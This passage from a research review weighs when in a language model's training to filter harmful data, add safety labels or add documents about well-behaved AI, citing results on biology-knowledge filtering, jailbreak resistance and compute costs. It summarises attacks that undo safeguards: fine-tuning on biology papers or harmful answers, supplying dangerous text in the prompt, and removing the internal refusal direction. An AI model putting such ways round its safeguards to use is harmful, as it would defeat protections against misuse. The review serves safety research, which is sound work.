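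Three seeds may be too few to detect small effects. If misalignment rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of two points (an invented figure), the difference between two three-model averages would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 3.2-point gap between Tice and colleagues' aligned models on article questions would be only about two standard errors. Comparing sibling models should reduce this noise, because they share their initial weights and most of their data.

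The three views predict different results:

| Measurement | Early training decides | Late data is enough | Best time depends on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different windows, same delay | The earliest window has the largest effect | Late windows work at least as well | The order differs between behaviours |
| Early window, longer delay | The effect levels off well above zero | The effect may fade almost completely | Recognition of harmful text may last while habits of refusal fade |
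| After post-training | Early effects last and late ones mostly disappear | Late effects last too | Durability differs between behaviours |
| Barrier to the untreated sibling | High after early windows and low after late ones | Late data changes behaviour whether or not there is a barrier | Barriers predict some behaviours but not others |
| Early and late windows together | Little better than early alone | Little better than late alone | Each window helps on different tests |

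If the first window's effect disappeared within 200 billion tokens while the last window's effect survived both that delay and post-training, that would be strong evidence against early commitment. The evidence against the late view would be similarly strong if only the first window still affected behaviour after post-training. A high barrier after the first window with no difference in behaviour would support the claim that early training fixes the basin, but would give developers no reason to add alignment data early.

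## When filtering, conditional training and data ordering would have to act

Developers planning a run today have to choose a schedule without results from such an experiment. The choice matters more for filtering than for labels or added documents. A filter that starts late doesn't remove what the model has already learned, but labels or documents added late can still change how the model uses what it knows.

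### Removing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the finished models what the filter had removed. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on virology and laboratory methods. The facts it tests are fairly harmless but serve as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so the team discarded 405 questions that three other language models answered correctly from the options alone. In a harder version, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

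The strict filter uses only the blocklist, and the looser one also uses the classifier. Scores in the table are percentages. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
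| Strict | Looser | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Looser | Looser | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Looser | Strict | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

All four filtered models scored close to chance when they rated answers separately, and none lost more than about half a point of general ability. However, all four had a filter in both stages, so the study doesn't show what filtering only one stage would do. The two models with a different filter in each stage scored about the same, but this is weak evidence about timing because even the looser filter was effective.

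The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, including papers behind the test questions. The filtered models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as existing post-training safeguards had. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. It quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, but the same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

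O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not much for an attacker with the computers and skills to run 100. They think good training data may be harder to obtain, since the WMDP documents and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous paper in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text in the prompt.

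A filter for dangerous knowledge has to start at the first token, whatever the truth about basins. Let $L_K$ be the loss on text about the dangerous subject and $L_R$ the loss on the text that remains after filtering. One training step on the remaining text, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on the dangerous subject by about

$$\Delta L_K\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_K\cdot\nabla L_R.$$

The model forgets the subject only if this change is positive, which requires the two gradients to oppose each other. Filtering doesn't ensure that they do. Ordinary biology that stays in the data may even align them and preserve the dangerous knowledge. Leaving a text out of later training therefore doesn't reliably make a model unlearn it.

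Wei and colleagues found that models forget particular passages as a side effect of other training. For language models, *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) found little difference in memorisation between examples inserted 10% and 50% of the way through training.

But a model can recover what it seemed to have forgotten. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that some forgotten email addresses became extractable again when later training text shared short sequences of tokens with them. A scientific subject is probably harder to forget than an email address, because many documents repeat the same facts and related material stays in the corpus.

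A filter could stop early only if early training fixed what a model can learn, so that a developer could readmit the dangerous text near the end without much harm. It is much safer to assume that models can still learn late in training and to keep filtering to the last token. Wei and colleagues found that models recalled late insertions better than early ones. Late filtering is especially important because midtraining data often contains more science than ordinary web text does. Academic papers made up 23% of the tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' midtraining mixture.

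A direct test would take fairly little compute. O'Brien and colleagues have released checkpoints from the end of pretraining, with and without filtering. Someone could midtrain the filtered checkpoint on unfiltered data and the unfiltered checkpoint on filtered data. The team puts a full run at about 15,600 H100 GPU-hours, so each 50-billion-token branch would take roughly 1,400, assuming compute scales with the number of tokens.

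Even a filter that runs throughout training can miss knowledge that a model infers from permitted text. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with invented drugs and small models of 135 million parameters. It treated stating that a drug causes heart failure as acceptable, but answering a request for a drug that causes it as harmful. After the researchers removed every text that answered such requests, the model could still infer the answers from the remaining texts. It gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests when the researchers supplied the opening words of the reply, and to 43.2% after benign fine-tuning. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

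### Filtering to change dispositions

Filtering harmful text is less effective at changing how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a tendency to be abusive or comply with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. When they attacked Maini and colleagues' models with fine-tuning, the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant than the unfiltered ones.

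Minder and colleagues excluded harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens, from the training loss for one of their three-billion-parameter models. In a ranking of values based on the model's choices in moral dilemmas, learning and creativity came first, as they did for the unfiltered model. Truthfulness and justice came first for the models trained with constitution-based reflections from the start. Tice and colleagues likewise found that filtering out discussion of AI had less effect than adding aligned documents.

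Filtering can still change what a model writes by default. Korbak and colleagues found that filtering was among their best methods for reducing undesirable text, including under adversarial prompts, but it lowered general ability more than any other method on two of their three tasks. Their models only continued text, so the result doesn't show how a filtered assistant would respond to a harmful request.

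Filtering for dispositions, unlike filtering for knowledge, could start late in training. A disposition depends on which of several possible continuations the model prefers, and later text can change that preference without erasing anything. If early training determines the preference, the filter would have to cover the first part of the run and could perhaps be relaxed afterwards. If late data is enough to change it, filtering only the final stage might be sufficient. Of the experiments here, only Bruijns and colleagues' work with artificial sentences, where holding back rule-breaking text early in training helped, distinguishes between these possibilities.

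### Labelling text in conditional training

Labels should stay in the data until the end so that the model doesn't forget what they mean, but the early and late views differ on when they should begin. On the early view, they should be there from the first token, while the model is forming the features that separate good text from bad. On the late view, a developer could label only the last part of the corpus and wouldn't have to classify the rest.

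In the best-known early comparison, Korbak and colleagues (2023) trained models with only 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion training tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding revealing personal information and following a Python style guide. Marking good and bad segments throughout training reduced the average toxicity score of the model's unprompted text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model performed about as well as an ordinary one on general language tests.

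To test a later start, the team took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of training and introduced feedback for the rest, using markers or one of their other methods. Markers throughout training gave the best scores on all three tasks. The model with markers throughout produced 0.0013 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 and 0.0023 for the best models with feedback in only the last half and the last tenth. The researchers then had another language model search for prompts that would elicit personal information. The model with markers throughout scored as badly after ten rounds as a late-start model did after one.

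Korbak and colleagues conclude that developers should use human preferences from the start of training. But the models that received feedback only late in training got half or a tenth as much of it, and the researchers say that alignment is closely tied to the amount of feedback. Those models also had their learning-rate schedule restarted. No model had labels only at the start, so the results support labelling more of the data but don't show that the earliest labels matter most.

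Later work has supported keeping bad text and labelling it. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 developers got good results on toxicity by marking only a fraction of the pretraining data. Maini and colleagues' warning tag also reduced harmful answers in models more than ten times as large. Support for starting at the first token is more qualified, because Sam and colleagues found that the earliest start was generally best only when a search procedure used the tag.

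Li and colleagues' method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, puts a short verdict after each passage instead of a marker in front of it. This trains the model to judge what it has just read or written. They split documents into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier label each one safe or unsafe. After an unsafe verdict, they inserted a marker that ends the text, so a model that judges its own answer unsafe should stop writing.

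They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text with these verdicts, then fine-tuned it on conversations that also contained them. A comparison model had the verdicts only in fine-tuning. The model with verdicts in both stages recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, against 80.4% for the comparison model. It raised slightly more false alarms, as 94.9% of the answers it labelled unsafe were unsafe, against 97.8% for the comparison model. The model with verdicts in both stages was also harder to attack with adversarial prompts, as were versions with 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

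Both models still gave verdicts after benign fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. During fine-tuning on harmful answers, the comparison model soon stopped giving them, while the model trained on verdicts in both stages largely continued. This result favours starting before post-training, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of starting early from that of training on many more examples.

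The protection also depended on two measures that only a developer who controls the model can enforce. The developer mixes about 30 of the original fine-tuning examples into the new data and ends each prompt with the marker that opens a verdict, so the model has to begin its answer by judging the request. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

| Fine-tuning data | With both measures | With neither |
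|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Harmful answers | 7.0 | 79.5 |

Including verdicts throughout pretraining therefore doesn't protect a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. O'Brien and colleagues' filter protects such a model better, presumably because an attacker has to teach the model a missing subject rather than suppress a habit.

The comparison model's ability to recognise unsafe answers improved quickly with size, though it remained behind. Li and colleagues suggest that for larger models, adding verdicts to a later portion of the pretraining corpus may be enough. The late view would predict this, but they did not test the suggestion.

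### Adding documents from a late checkpoint

A developer can start conditional training or add documents at a late checkpoint. If they save the weights and optimiser state at that point, they can resume training several times with different documents, labels or learning rates. They cannot change the data the model has already trained on, or its order. They can therefore wait until the checkpoint is ready to decide whether to put alignment documents last, but they must decide before training starts whether to hold back harmful text until the model has learned the basics.

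Developers can restore knowledge they filtered out more reliably than they can remove knowledge a model has already learned. A developer who filtered out too much biology can add some back in midtraining, although if models commit early, the model might never use it as well as if it had seen it from the start. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest giving trusted users a version that can look up the missing information in a database.

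The strongest evidence that some added text should come early is from Minder and colleagues, who found that early reflections improved choices in moral dilemmas, while midtraining was enough for resistance to jailbreaks. Later fine-tuning results support this division. Increasing the share of safety examples from 0% to 60% improved resistance to jailbreaks, with most of the gain coming by 5%, but had little effect on the dilemmas or the constitution questions, where the models with early reflections stayed ahead.

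The researchers also removed the internal direction that controls refusals from each finished model. This broke refusals in all of them, but the models with early reflections remained the most aligned on the dilemmas and the constitution questions. A developer can therefore probably branch late to get a model to refuse harmful requests, but these results favour starting early to change what it prioritises in an unfamiliar dilemma. The results come from one training configuration with a single seed, and the researchers inferred the models' choices from the probabilities they gave to the listed options, rather than from free answers.

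Branching early takes more compute because pretraining has to resume after the intervention. The Manifund proposal plans 160 interventions on three-billion-parameter models, which take 1,600 H200 GPU-hours in total, or ten each. Resuming pretraining after the early interventions takes 160,000 GPU-hours across 32 runs, or 5,000 each on average. An intervention at the last checkpoint requires no further pretraining.

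Late branches also reduce the compute wasted on mistakes, which are common. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false information about dangerous biology, hoping to make their filtered models harder to retrain. The documents did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on them often increased the models' scores on the biology questions. Because the team added the documents in midtraining, each attempt took about a tenth of the compute of a full run.

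Minder and colleagues found that writing reflections in the third person, a seemingly small choice of style, could also undo the benefit. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, third-person reflections left constitution scores close to those of an untreated model. A developer who made that choice in a full-length run and discovered the problem at the end would have to start again.

### A worked decision

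Suppose a developer is about to train a model like Tice and colleagues', with 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining, and wants to add documents about well-behaved AI. A full run costs about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. If the documents first appear after $s$ billion tokens and turn out to be a mistake, the cost of going back and trying again is roughly

$$C(s)=20{,}000\times\frac{550-s}{550}.$$

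This gives 20,000 hours if the documents start at the first token, about 10,900 if they start at 250 billion tokens and about 1,800 if they start at midtraining. At the $1.75 per hour that Tice and colleagues assume, restarting completely costs $35,000 and repeating midtraining costs about $3,200. The midtraining estimate is probably somewhat low, because midtraining uses longer texts, which take more computation per token.

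The first attempt takes about the same computing time in every case, since the documents replace ordinary text. The schedules differ in what it costs to correct a mistake. If $q$ is the probability that the developer will need to redo the intervention once, starting at the first token adds an expected cost of

$$q\,(20{,}000-1{,}800)=18{,}200\,q$$

A mistake would add 18,200 GPU-hours compared with starting at midtraining. With a one-in-four chance of a mistake, the expected addition is 4,550 hours, or about $8,000. A small developer might pay this for more durable alignment. For a run that costs $100 million, the same proportions give an expected extra cost of about $23 million, along with the delay.

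A small pilot run would lower the risk of a mistake but could mislead the developer about timing. In Minder and colleagues' smaller experiment, for example, starting early gave a much smaller advantage on the dilemmas than it did in the larger one. The developer would also have to post-train each pilot model, because Tice and colleagues' rankings changed at that stage.

The table shows what the developer could lose with each schedule if each view is true. "Early only" means the documents stop well before midtraining.

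| Schedule | If early training decides | If late data is enough | If the best time depends on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early only | Little alignment, but correcting a mistake takes a new run (20,000 hours) | Most of the effect may fade; adding documents in midtraining can restore it (1,800 hours) | Resistance to jailbreaks may suffer; midtraining can repair that, but not a mistake in the early documents |
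| Late only | The lasting part of the effect, which only a new run can supply | Little; the developer can replace the documents for 1,800 hours | Changes in values may be weak; the developer can still revise refusals cheaply |
| Throughout | Some general ability, and the chance to correct the early documents without a new run | Some general ability, with no benefit from the early documents; new midtraining can correct a mistake | Some documents come at a poor time; new midtraining can correct only what responds to late data |

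Including the documents throughout training protects the developer against being wrong about timing, but makes mistakes in their content harder to fix. If the documents teach something harmful and early training determines the outcome, repeating midtraining with better documents won't fix the model. A developer who includes them only in midtraining may miss a lasting benefit, but can go back to a checkpoint from before they were added and try again.

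Suppose the budget is 25,000 GPU-hours, enough for one full run and two repeats of midtraining. If the alignment documents are untested, it makes sense to save them for midtraining, where the developer has three chances to get them right. If the same documents have already worked in a finished model of similar size, the risk of a mistake is smaller, and using them throughout training is easier to justify. In either case, a developer who also wants to keep dangerous biology out of the model has to filter it out of the training data from the first token to the last.
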